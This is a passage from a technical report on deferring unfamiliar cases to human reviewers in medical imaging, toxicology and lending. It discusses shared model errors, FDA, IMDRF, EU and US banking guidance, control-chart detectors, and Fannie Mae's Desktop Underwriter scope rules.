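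An operator who is short of human reviewers could send deferred cases to a larger model. It can handle far more cases, but its average accuracy may be misleading for the same reason as a dermatologist's. Suppose a classifier errs on 500 of 10,000 cases and a larger model on 200. A detector defers 500 cases, of which 250 are classifier errors. The benefit depends on where the larger model's 200 errors fall:

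| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's errors on the 500 cases the classifier gets wrong | 10 | 150 |
| Larger model's errors on the other 9,500 | 190 | 50 |
| Expected errors on the 500 deferred cases | 10 | 76 |
| Errors that deferral prevents | 240 | 174 |

The larger model is right 98% of the time overall in both columns. On the deferred cases, it is wrong 2% of the time if its errors are independent of the classifier's and about 15% of the time if they are shared. Deferral still helps when the errors are shared, but less than the model's average accuracy would suggest.

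Shared training data can make the two models' errors overlap much more. If a disease is missing from both models' classes, both will misclassify it, so deferring those cases prevents no errors. Wrong labels in shared training data can have a similar effect, as in Jitkrittum and colleagues' test with random labels.

Training the second model on different data may reduce the overlap but leave it with gaps of its own, like the dog specialist that could not recognise most other objects. Different training also doesn't guarantee independent errors. Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers used many different image encoders, but heavy cloud sharply lowered their average accuracy, so replacing one with another would have helped little. The people in the Serengeti study also shared many of the model's errors, probably because some animals were hard to see.

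Agreement between the classifier and the larger model is weak evidence that a deferred case is safe to decide automatically, because both models can make the same error. An operator can check for shared errors by running both models on labelled cases and seeing whether the larger model is wrong more often on the cases the classifier got wrong than on those it got right. The sample should include cases from after the inputs shifted, since models that err independently on ordinary images may make the same errors on images from a new camera.

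## What a documented training set assures in medicine

A hospital that has just installed a classifier has few labelled cases from its own scanners, so it can't yet count the classifier's errors, but it can read the developer's description of the training and test data. Good documentation establishes which patients and clinics the developer sampled, which equipment produced the images, and how clinicians determined the correct diagnoses. It can't establish how accurate the classifier will be at the new hospital or how many unfamiliar cases a detector will miss.

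Documentation can still improve a forecast. If the developer reports an error rate $e_g$ for each group $g$ of cases, and the hospital knows what share $q_g$ of its own cases belongs to each group, the hospital can expect an overall error rate of

$$
\mathrm{err}_{\text{hospital}}=\sum_g q_g\,e_g
$$

Suppose 70% of the developer's test X-rays came from newer machines, with a 5% error rate, and 30% from older ones, with a 15% error rate. The developer's overall error rate is 8%, but a hospital that takes 80% of its X-rays on older machines should expect 13%. This estimate is right only if the classifier's error rate for each group is the same at the hospital as in the developer's test. Different exposure settings or a different mix of illnesses could change those rates, and the test provides no error rate for a group it didn't include.

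### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, developers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical devices. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what developers of AI devices should submit. The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency then made the final version a top priority for the following 12 months. A year earlier, FDA had put it on a second-tier list.

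The FDA asks developers which clinics supplied the training and test data, when they supplied it, how many cases there are, and what limitations the data have. Developers should also explain how they established the correct answers and how uncertain those answers are. If clinicians provided the answers, the FDA asks how many took part, what qualifications they had, and how much they disagreed.

Developers should also show that the data represent the intended patients. The FDA lists disease severity and subtype, sex, age, race, ethnicity, equipment and imaging protocols among the characteristics to compare. It considers data from a single site generally insufficient and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the team that builds the model should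 have no access to the test data.

Separate sites matter because a classifier can learn from accidental clues. The FDA's examples include a data set in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, and melanoma photographs with a ruler in them. If the test images have the same flaw, the classifier will look accurate for the wrong reason. Totals may not reveal the problem. If half the images show melanomas and half come from camera A, the data set looks balanced, but every melanoma could have come from camera A, which only a table of diagnoses by camera would show.

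The FDA recommends reporting results by subgroup, including by clinic and brand of equipment. But a subgroup doesn't have to be large enough for a statistically conclusive result unless the developer makes a specific claim about it. If a classifier finds the disease in 27 of a subgroup's 30 patients who have it, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. A hospital that mainly treats such patients would know little about how often the classifier would miss the disease.

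### Stated limits and monitoring

The FDA wants a device's labeling (the information supplied with it, such as its manual) to cover the development data, performance in important subgroups and all known limitations. If a device receives images from another machine, the labeling should name the compatible machines or specifications and the acceptable imaging protocols. A hospital could use that list as a simple deferral rule and send every image from an unlisted machine to a radiologist. This rule needs no familiarity score, but it won't flag an unusual patient scanned on a listed machine.

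Developers should also describe any algorithm that checks input quality, which would include a familiarity detector used for that purpose. For devices that help clinicians interpret images, the FDA says the main evidence typically comes from studies that compare how clinicians perform with and without the device. A developer of a deferral system would need to include deferred cases in such a study, because a deferral notice can change what clinicians do.

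The FDA accepts that testing before release may not completely control the risks, since patients, diseases and equipment change. It suggests that monitoring plans track shifts in inputs, patient demographics and disease prevalence, as well as corrupted data and changes in how people use the device. It also notes that such changes don't always raise concerns about harm, consistent with the studies where batch monitors flagged benign shifts.

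The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. A separate final guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), covers plans for updating an AI device after release.

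### International principles

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives similar advice in less detail in the ten principles of *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). According to *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025), these principles are practically identical to those the US, the UK and Canada presented in 2021.

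Under the principles, data for training, testing and monitoring should represent the intended patients, the setting and the measurements well enough for results to generalise. External validation should be proportionate to the risk. Users should receive information about acceptable inputs and known limitations, and developers should test how well clinicians and the device perform together. The principles set no numerical standards, so two developers could follow them with very different amounts of evidence. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) builds on the principles and links them to the stages of a device's life.

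Documentation is harder to obtain for devices built on another company's large general-purpose model, known as a foundation model. In draft guidance, the FDA asks developers who use a pretrained model to specify its training data. But in an August 2026 discussion paper, it noted that many generative devices use outside models with limited transparency about their training data. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's alternative, which resembles how clinicians qualify. A device would first pass benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safety, then show that it works under real or clinically representative conditions.

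A developer in this position could still build a familiarity detector by measuring how far each input is from its own test cases. A high familiarity score would then mean that the input resembles cases on which the developer has checked the device, which may be more useful for deferral than resemblance to training data that nobody checked.

### A detector based on control charts

FDA scientists have also built a detector with colleagues at two universities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines image features with control charts, which factories use to spot changes in a production process.

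Their detector averages the features of all training images into a single vector $\bar f$ and scores each image by the cosine between its own features and that average. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training images' scores, the detector flags an image when

$$
\bigl|\cos\bigl(f(x),\bar f\bigr)-\mu\bigr|>3\sigma
$$

If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 0.3% of ordinary images would fall outside these limits.

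Zamzmi and colleagues first tested the method on CT slices of the abdomen, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. They treated horizontal slices as ordinary images and slices in the other two directions as foreign. They then used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health as the ordinary images. The foreign images were other kinds of scan, children's chest X-rays, or chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital.

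| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Foreign images flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | CT slices in other directions | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| US chest X-rays | Spanish chest X-rays | 85.2% | 17.4% |

The CT result is less impressive than it looks, because the network that supplied the features was trained on labelled examples of both ordinary and foreign slices. With features from a network trained without labels, the detector flagged only 1.4% of the foreign slices. The chest X-ray tests are more realistic because their network was trained only to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays, using no foreign images.

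All four false alarm rates exceed 0.3%, three of them by a wide margin. One likely reason is that Zamzmi and colleagues set the limits using training images instead of held-out cases, so the bound on false alarms that Bates and colleagues proved doesn't apply. A fixed detector should have about the same false alarm rate whenever the ordinary images come from the same source, so the range from 0.9% to 17.4% suggests that the chest X-ray tests used different settings or samples.

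To detect gradual drift, Zamzmi and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day. For a fall in similarity, the running total is

$$
D_i=\max\bigl(0,\;D_{i-1}+\mu_0-x_i-k\bigr)
$$

Here $x_i$ is the average score on day $i$, $\mu_0$ is the normal average, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart commonly raises an alarm when $D_i$ exceeds four standard deviations. Suppose the daily average drops by 1.5 standard deviations and stays there. With $k$ at half a standard deviation, each day adds one standard deviation to $D_i$, so the alarm comes on the fifth day, although no single day is outside the three-sigma limits.

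A simulated clinic received 100 images a day for 60 days. At most 1% were foreign in the first month. In the second month, the share rose to 3–5% for CT slices and 2–4% for scans other than chest X-rays. The cumulative chart detected the change within two days for CT and on the first day for the other scans. A three-sigma chart of daily averages flagged the CT change on day 34 and worked less well on the other scans. When children's X-rays rose to 3–5%, the cumulative chart detected the change quickly, but it had raised false alarms beforehand.

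These results support using the detector to monitor batches more than to defer single cases. If 4 of a day's 100 X-rays show children, then at the rates in the table the detector would flag 3 or 4 of them, along with about 14 X-rays of adults. Zamzmi and colleagues also caution that an alarm doesn't identify its cause. The children's X-rays came from a different collection, so the detector may have responded to the hospital or its equipment as well as to age. The percentages also count foreign images, not wrong diagnoses.

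### A chest X-ray system in Vietnam

One Vietnamese system performed much worse at a new hospital although its developers had described their data in some detail. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) connected the system, VinDr-CXR, to the image archive of Phu Tho General Hospital and compared its results with radiologists' reports for 6,285 examinations from the last two months of 2020. Its F1 score for detecting abnormal X-rays fell from 0.831 on the developers' own validation images to 0.653 at the hospital. There, it missed about 550 of 1,756 abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged about 730 of 4,529 normal ones.

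The classifier had been trained on 38,065 X-rays from other Vietnamese hospitals, each labelled by at least one radiologist. The developers' data included both computed and digital radiography, and Phu Tho used only digital, so checking its equipment type against the documentation would have found nothing unusual.

The system also screened for unsuitable inputs. It first read each file's tags to confirm that the image was a chest X-ray. A small network then checked that the X-ray beam had passed from back to front, the only view the classifier was trained on. This network had an F1 score of 0.980 on validation images. Such checks can reject an image of a knee, but they aren't designed to catch a standard chest X-ray that the classifier will misread.

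Part of the fall has a simple explanation. In the training data, 48.4% of X-rays were abnormal, compared with 27.9% at the hospital. If $\pi$ is the share of abnormal X-rays, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, then

$$
F_1=\frac{2\pi s}{\pi(1+s)+(1-\pi)(1-t)}
$$

At the hospital, the system had a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 83.9%. With those rates, its F1 score would have been about 0.74 if 48.4% of the X-rays had been abnormal. If the validation images had the same mix of normal and abnormal X-rays as the training images, the change in mix accounts for almost half of the fall in F1 score. The hospital could have anticipated that part of the fall by comparing the documented share of abnormal X-rays with its own.

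The rest may reflect both real errors and a different standard for the correct answer. Radiologists at the hospital had clinical information that the system lacked. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a report as normal only if it contained a standard phrase for each of four regions of the chest. If a radiologist described a healthy lung in different words, a correct "normal" prediction would have counted as an error.

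Many of the missed X-rays showed broken ribs or collarbones. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is that only 0.46% of the training examples were labeled with such fractures. VinDr-CXR had a second model that located specific injuries, and in the developers' tests it did better on rib and collarbone fractures than its average across 17 types of finding. But it received only X-rays that the first classifier had called abnormal, so it could not detect the fractures that the classifier had missed.

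Documentation can reveal a gap like this, but someone still has to act on it. The FDA's draft guidance describes a training set with few cases of a rare presentation, and suggests that users would benefit from knowing this when the model proposes that diagnosis. In Vietnam, though, the system called fractured chests normal, so a warning shown only with positive results would not have helped. The hospital would have needed a rule based on the gap, such as sending every patient with a suspected fracture to a radiologist regardless of the system's output.

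Nguyen and colleagues are still reasonably confident in using the system. They point out that four radiologists in an earlier study averaged an F1 score of only 0.387 for pneumonia. This is weak support, because finding one disease is a different task from finding any abnormality, and the F1 score depends on how common the target is.

### Chemicals outside a model's domain

Chemical regulation offers the closest precedent for deferring unfamiliar cases. Toxicologists use computer models called (quantitative) structure–activity relationships, or (Q)SARs, to predict a chemical's effects from its structure. In 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. Under these principles, a model that regulators consider should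 come with a defined endpoint (the effect the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

The applicability domain is the set of chemicals for which the model is meant to work. Developers often define it by the structures or properties of the training chemicals. A simple version might exclude any chemical that is heavier than every training chemical or contains a fragment found in none of them. Methods differ between programs, so one program may accept a chemical that another rejects.

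A sound model can still give a poor prediction for a particular chemical, so OECD (2023) added principles and checklists for individual predictions. Slides from ASCCT, a society for computational toxicology, list four requirements: correct input, a substance within the applicability domain, a reliable prediction and an outcome fit for its purpose. Because domain and reliability are separate requirements, a chemical's resemblance to the training set doesn't prove that the prediction is right. In the UK, COM's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* also recommends that the substance fall within the model's domain.

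These models have a direct role in drug safety. Manufacturing can leave traces of other chemicals in a drug, and some of these impurities might damage DNA. ICH M7, an international guideline for drug makers, covers how to assess and limit them. When no test data exist, a company uses two models, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) show how the results determine the next step:

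| Result of the two models | Next step |
|---|---|
| Both predict that the impurity is harmless to DNA | Treat it as non-mutagenic |
| Both predict that it damages DNA | Test it, limit its amount, or show that manufacturing removes it |
| They disagree, or a model gives no prediction | Use expert review to reach a conclusion |

An out-of-domain result counts as inconclusive and belongs in the last row, so an impurity with one reassuring prediction and one out-of-domain result doesn't pass automatically. The reviewer can compare the impurity with similar chemicals whose test results are known, check whether any part of it could react with DNA, or run another model whose domain includes it. If doubt remains, a laboratory can run an Ames test, which checks whether the impurity causes mutations in bacteria.

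Sources differ on when expert review is required. Lhasa Limited, which makes prediction software, describes it as required for every impurity. Under the more permissive guideline, expert review may support the analysis, especially when results are inconclusive. In draft answers to common questions, ICH (2020) cited a published procedure for out-of-domain results.

Toxicologists also count equivocal and out-of-domain results when they evaluate a model. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* defines coverage as the share of all chemicals tested that receive a clear prediction. A program that gives clear predictions for 170 of 200 impurities, equivocal results for 18 and out-of-domain results for 12 has 85% coverage. Narrowing the domain, like deferring more cases, may raise accuracy but lowers coverage.

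The precedent applies only partly to hospitals. A chemist can see which fragment put an impurity outside the domain, but a distance between neural-network features doesn't show a radiologist why an image is outside it. A drug also has a limited number of impurities, and the company can wait for a laboratory test, whereas a hospital may have thousands of images a day and some patients who can't wait.

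## What a documented training set assures in finance

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a drug company can send a doubtful impurity to a laboratory. Researchers call the lender's problem the selective labels problem. Even if a lender documents the terms and outcome of every loan it has made, its training set will contain no outcomes for the people it turned away. The model still has to assess new applicants who resemble them.

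### Refused applicants who look familiar

A familiarity score computed from all past applications can miss this gap, because a new applicant may resemble thousands of earlier ones, all of whom the lender refused.

A detector fitted only to applications that led to loans can still fail to defer an applicant unlike anyone the lender has financed. Suppose a lender always refused people whose debt payments exceeded 43% of their income, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average among its borrowers. Its detector uses the Mahalanobis distance over 20 uncorrelated, roughly normal features and defers anyone whose squared distance exceeds 31.4, a cutoff that about 5% of borrowers exceed. A new applicant has a debt ratio three standard deviations above average and is typical in every other way. The debt ratio adds 9 to the squared distance and the other 19 features add about 19, for a total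 of about 28. The model therefore decides the case, although the lender has never financed anyone with such a high ratio. A detector that used only the debt ratio would have a cutoff of 3.8 for the same 5% rate and would defer the applicant.

Loan officers may also act on information they don't record. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same income and credit history, and officers lend to the 600 who make a good impression in an interview. Of these, 30 default, or 5%. If 80 of the other 400 would have defaulted, the true rate for this profile is 11%. A model trained on the loans learns a default rate of 5%, and if the bank then drops the interviews, the model will underestimate the risk by more than half. All 1,000 applicants look familiar because the training set includes outcomes for people with identical records. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out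 that missing outcomes can make the link between features and outcomes appear to change, as it does under concept shift.

Sending these applicants to a reviewer doesn't necessarily supply the missing data. The reviewer has no outcomes for similar people either, and if she refuses them all, the next training set will lack those outcomes too.

### Estimating errors on all applicants

Ulichney and Coston propose a way to estimate a model's error on a new population when a past decision-maker determined which outcomes are known. It requires the features of past and new applicants, but outcomes only for the past applicants who received loans. Let $L$ be 1 if the model is wrong about an applicant and 0 if it is right, let $D$ be 1 if the lender granted the loan, and let $\pi(X)$ be the chance that a past applicant with features $X$ received one. Then

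$$
\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{old}}(X)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\cdot L\right]
$$

The first fraction gives more weight to the kinds of people who are more common among the new applicants. The second gives more weight to the kinds of people the lender usually refused, much as Gao and colleagues weight records of past interest rates.

Suppose a lender had 1,000 applicants, 800 with long credit histories and 200 with short ones. It lent to 720 of those with long histories, and its model was wrong about 36 of them (5%). It lent to 40 of those with short histories, and the model was wrong about 10 of them (25%). The lender now expands to a city where half the applicants have short histories.

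| Correction | Weight of a loan with a long history | Weight of a loan with a short history | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 6.1% |
| For the new mix of applicants only | 0.63 | 2.5 | 8.6% |
| For past refusals only | 1.11 | 5 | 9.0% |
| For both | 0.69 | 12.5 | 15.0% |

The correct estimate is 15%, the average of 5% and 25%. Most of it comes from the 25% rate, which is based on only 10 errors among 40 loans. With 7 errors, the estimate would be 11.3%, and with 13 it would be 18.8%.

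To reduce this instability, Ulichney and Coston first train a second model to predict how often the original model errs on each kind of applicant. They average its predictions over the new applicants, then use the weighted loans only to correct its mistakes. If the second model predicted error rates of 5% and 20% in the example, the average would be 12.5%. The loans to people with short histories show that 20% is five points too low, so the correction adds 2.5 points, bringing the estimate back to 15%. Small mistakes in the predictions and the weights then matter less, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two mistakes.

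Like Gao and colleagues' weighting, the method requires that officers based their decisions on recorded information and that every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. It also requires that the link between features and repayment be the same for old and new applicants, and that no kind of applicant be enormously more common among the new ones than among the old. No one can test directly from the data whether officers relied on recorded information. A strict 43% limit violates the second condition, because $\pi(X)$ is zero for anyone above it. The lender could get around this by granting a few loans above the limit at random, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

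Ulichney and Coston tested the method on hospital records, not loans. Using a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units, they trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different patients. In one experiment they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its overall accuracy was among the best, but at one hospital the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was most accurate.

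The researchers also used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, they estimated that the model's error at two of the new hospitals was well above its error on tested patients at the original hospital. Nobody knows the true error at the new hospitals, because untested patients have no results. In further simulations, every method they compared became more biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. Lenders that use strict cutoffs or give interviews a lot of weight may therefore get worse estimates than the hospital experiments suggest.

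### US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators leave lenders to decide how to handle gaps like these. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

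The guidance covers statistical models and conventional AI, which would include a classifier that scores loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks somewhat independently, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and announced the agencies' plan to request information on how banks use AI.

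The agencies advise banks to assess the quality and relevance of a model's data, and to consider testing the model on cases outside the training sample or from a later period. Validation should include assessing and documenting how the developers selected the data. A lender could use that record to explain whom it refused and why. But the guidance doesn't list what a description of training data should contain, as the FDA's draft does for medical devices. Its short passage on documentation is mainly about continuity of operations and tracking recommendations and exceptions.

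The agencies warn that applying a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty. They suggest further analysis and a review of existing controls before a bank does so, for instance before it uses a model built for existing customers on new ones. Validation should generally come before first use. If a bank can't wait, it can restrict the model or monitor it more closely.

Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. A lender can do this only for loans it granted, so a model could pass validation every year without anyone learning how it performs on the kinds of applicants the lender refuses. Monitoring should also consider changes in products, clients, market conditions and the relevance of the data. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, which includes learning about the data used to develop them, although vendors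 may keep some of it secret.

The guidance is not binding. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), ignoring it will not, on its own, lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. It exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so a system like the one that Alves and colleagues studied would not fall into this category. Four of the duties bear on training data and deferral:

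| Duty | What the Act requires | What remains open for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible, with a search for biases and gaps | How to represent applicants whose outcomes nobody knows |
| Technical documentation | An up-to-date description of the system, including where its data came from and how the developers selected and labelled them | How the model performs on people missing from the data |
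| Human oversight | People who can understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it | Which applications a person should review |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, stated in its instructions | What level is appropriate, and whether accuracy on past borrowers holds for all applicants |

The duty to search for gaps is the most relevant to selective labels. A developer who reports only the number of past loans would leave out the most important gap. Describing the lender's refusal policy as well would show users where the model lacks evidence. In the example of the expanding lender, a stated error rate of 6.1% would be accurate for past borrowers but far too low for applicants in the new city.

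These duties don't yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, known as the digital omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply to credit assessment and the other uses on the Act's list from December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

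The omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change might help more developers check whether past refusals left some groups almost absent from the training data.

### Loans that Desktop Underwriter cannot assess

Mortgage lending has a long-established scope check that uses written rules. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, offers them a program called Desktop Underwriter (DU), which estimates the risk that a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. DU returns separate results for loans it finds too risky ("Refer with Caution") and loans it cannot assess ("Out of Scope").

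Fannie Mae's rule, which Homebuyer.com reproduces in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, defines Out of Scope to mean that Desktop Underwriter (DU) cannot underwrite the product, mortgage or borrower. The lender must then underwrite the loan manually, with a person assessing it. The wording dates from 2009, and the official guide still listed the topic in November 2026.

One trigger appears in Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2018). A borrower with a credit score but only medical accounts on her credit report was Out of Scope, because such accounts gave DU too little information. The guide's current page on credit scores no longer includes this condition.

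The 2022 edition of Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* set conditions for loans on which no borrower had a credit score. All borrowers had to live in the property as their main home, and the loan had to be a fixed-rate purchase or limited refinancing loan within the general size limits. Desktop Underwriter returned Out of Scope if a loan failed any of these conditions. Fannie Mae has since revised them, so they serve here only as an example of how the check works.

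When an underwriter takes over a decision, Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) requires the lender to evaluate the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income, and how the risks combine. The lender must also check that the information is accurate, judge whether the property is adequate security, and document the reasons for its decision.

The underwriter must also apply fixed limits, some stricter than DU's. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) generally requires borrowers with credit scores to have at least 620 for a fixed-rate loan or 640 for an adjustable-rate one, while DU has no minimum. Revised manual requirements, which align the fixed-rate and adjustable-rate minimums, will apply to loans sold to Fannie Mae from February 22, 2027.

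For a borrower without a score, Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025) sets out separate rules for manual underwriting:

- The property must be a single-unit main home, although DU accepts up to four units.
- The loan must be a purchase or limited refinancing within the baseline size limit.
- Total debt payments may not exceed 36% of income.
- The lender must document another kind of credit history for each borrower without a score.
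- If no borrower can document past housing payments, such as rent, the borrowers need savings to cover 12 months of payments.

Suppose a couple without credit scores earns $6,000 a month and would owe $2,500 a month in total, or 42% of their income. The manual limit is $2,160, so an underwriter would have to turn them down even if she were convinced they would repay. DU's 2022 rules allowed such borrowers a ratio of up to 50% if the overall risk was acceptable. An Out of Scope result would therefore amount to a refusal unless the couple borrowed less or paid off other debts.

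Some loan programs have no manual route. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS Guide* (2026) describes a program for large mortgages that does not accept Out of Scope results. An applicant who receives one would have to find another program or lender.

Fannie Mae recommends Desktop Underwriter (DU) to lenders who want a "more precise or definitive recommendation", and doesn't claim that human underwriters are better in general. Out of Scope loans go to manual review because DU lacks information or rules for them, and a person can look for other evidence, such as rent payments. That is a plausible advantage, but it doesn't show how often underwriters are right about these loans, and lenders will learn the outcomes only of the ones they approve.

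### Written rules and familiarity scores

A written scope rule and a familiarity score would often defer different people. The borrower who has only medical accounts might have a typical credit score, income and debts, so a detector that used only those features would pass her, while the 2018 rule deferred her. If someone enters an applicant's monthly income as $60,000 instead of $6,000, the applicant might satisfy every scope rule but have a very low familiarity score.

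| | Written scope rule | Familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for deferral | A condition that someone wrote down in advance | Distance from past cases, or their estimated density |
| Explanation for the reviewer | Can name the condition that failed | A number that may combine many small differences |
| Unusual cases that nobody foresaw | Passes them if they meet the listed conditions | May flag them if the features reflect what is unusual |
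| Cases near a limit | Treats 42.9% and 43.1% differently | Usually treats them almost alike |
| Updating | Someone has to revise the rule | The developer recomputes the score from new data and resets the threshold |

The reviewer benefits most from the explanation of why a case was deferred. If the reason is a missing credit history, the underwriter knows to ask for rent records. A chemist benefits similarly from knowing which fragment puts an impurity outside a model's domain.

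Written rules can also be wrong. In 2020, DU mistakenly returned Out of Scope for an entire mortgage program in Virginia, and Virginia Housing (2021) announced the correction the following January. The program did not allow manual underwriting, which is the usual next step. A sudden rise in the share of deferred cases would reveal this kind of error, but not a rule that wrongly let cases through.

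Rules also reflect choices that the people who write them may later reverse. Until November 2025, DU required a minimum credit score of 620. According to the 2025 edition of Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, DU then replaced this minimum with its own assessment of credit risk. After that, an applicant with a score of 610 could qualify without any change in her finances.

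Under SR 26-2, a bank might check familiarity scores and scope rules differently. A familiarity score is a statistical method, so the advice on validation and monitoring would probably cover it. The guidance excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which may leave out many scope rules. A bank would then need its own procedure for testing the excluded rules.

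Written rules have an advantage when labels are selective, because the lender can base them on what it knows about its past decisions. The lender that never lent above a 43% debt ratio can defer everyone above it, including the applicant whom the Mahalanobis detector passed. This works only if the documentation records the old refusal policy as well as the loans. These rules can't identify applicants whom officers would have refused after an interview, because nothing in the records distinguishes them from the people who received loans.
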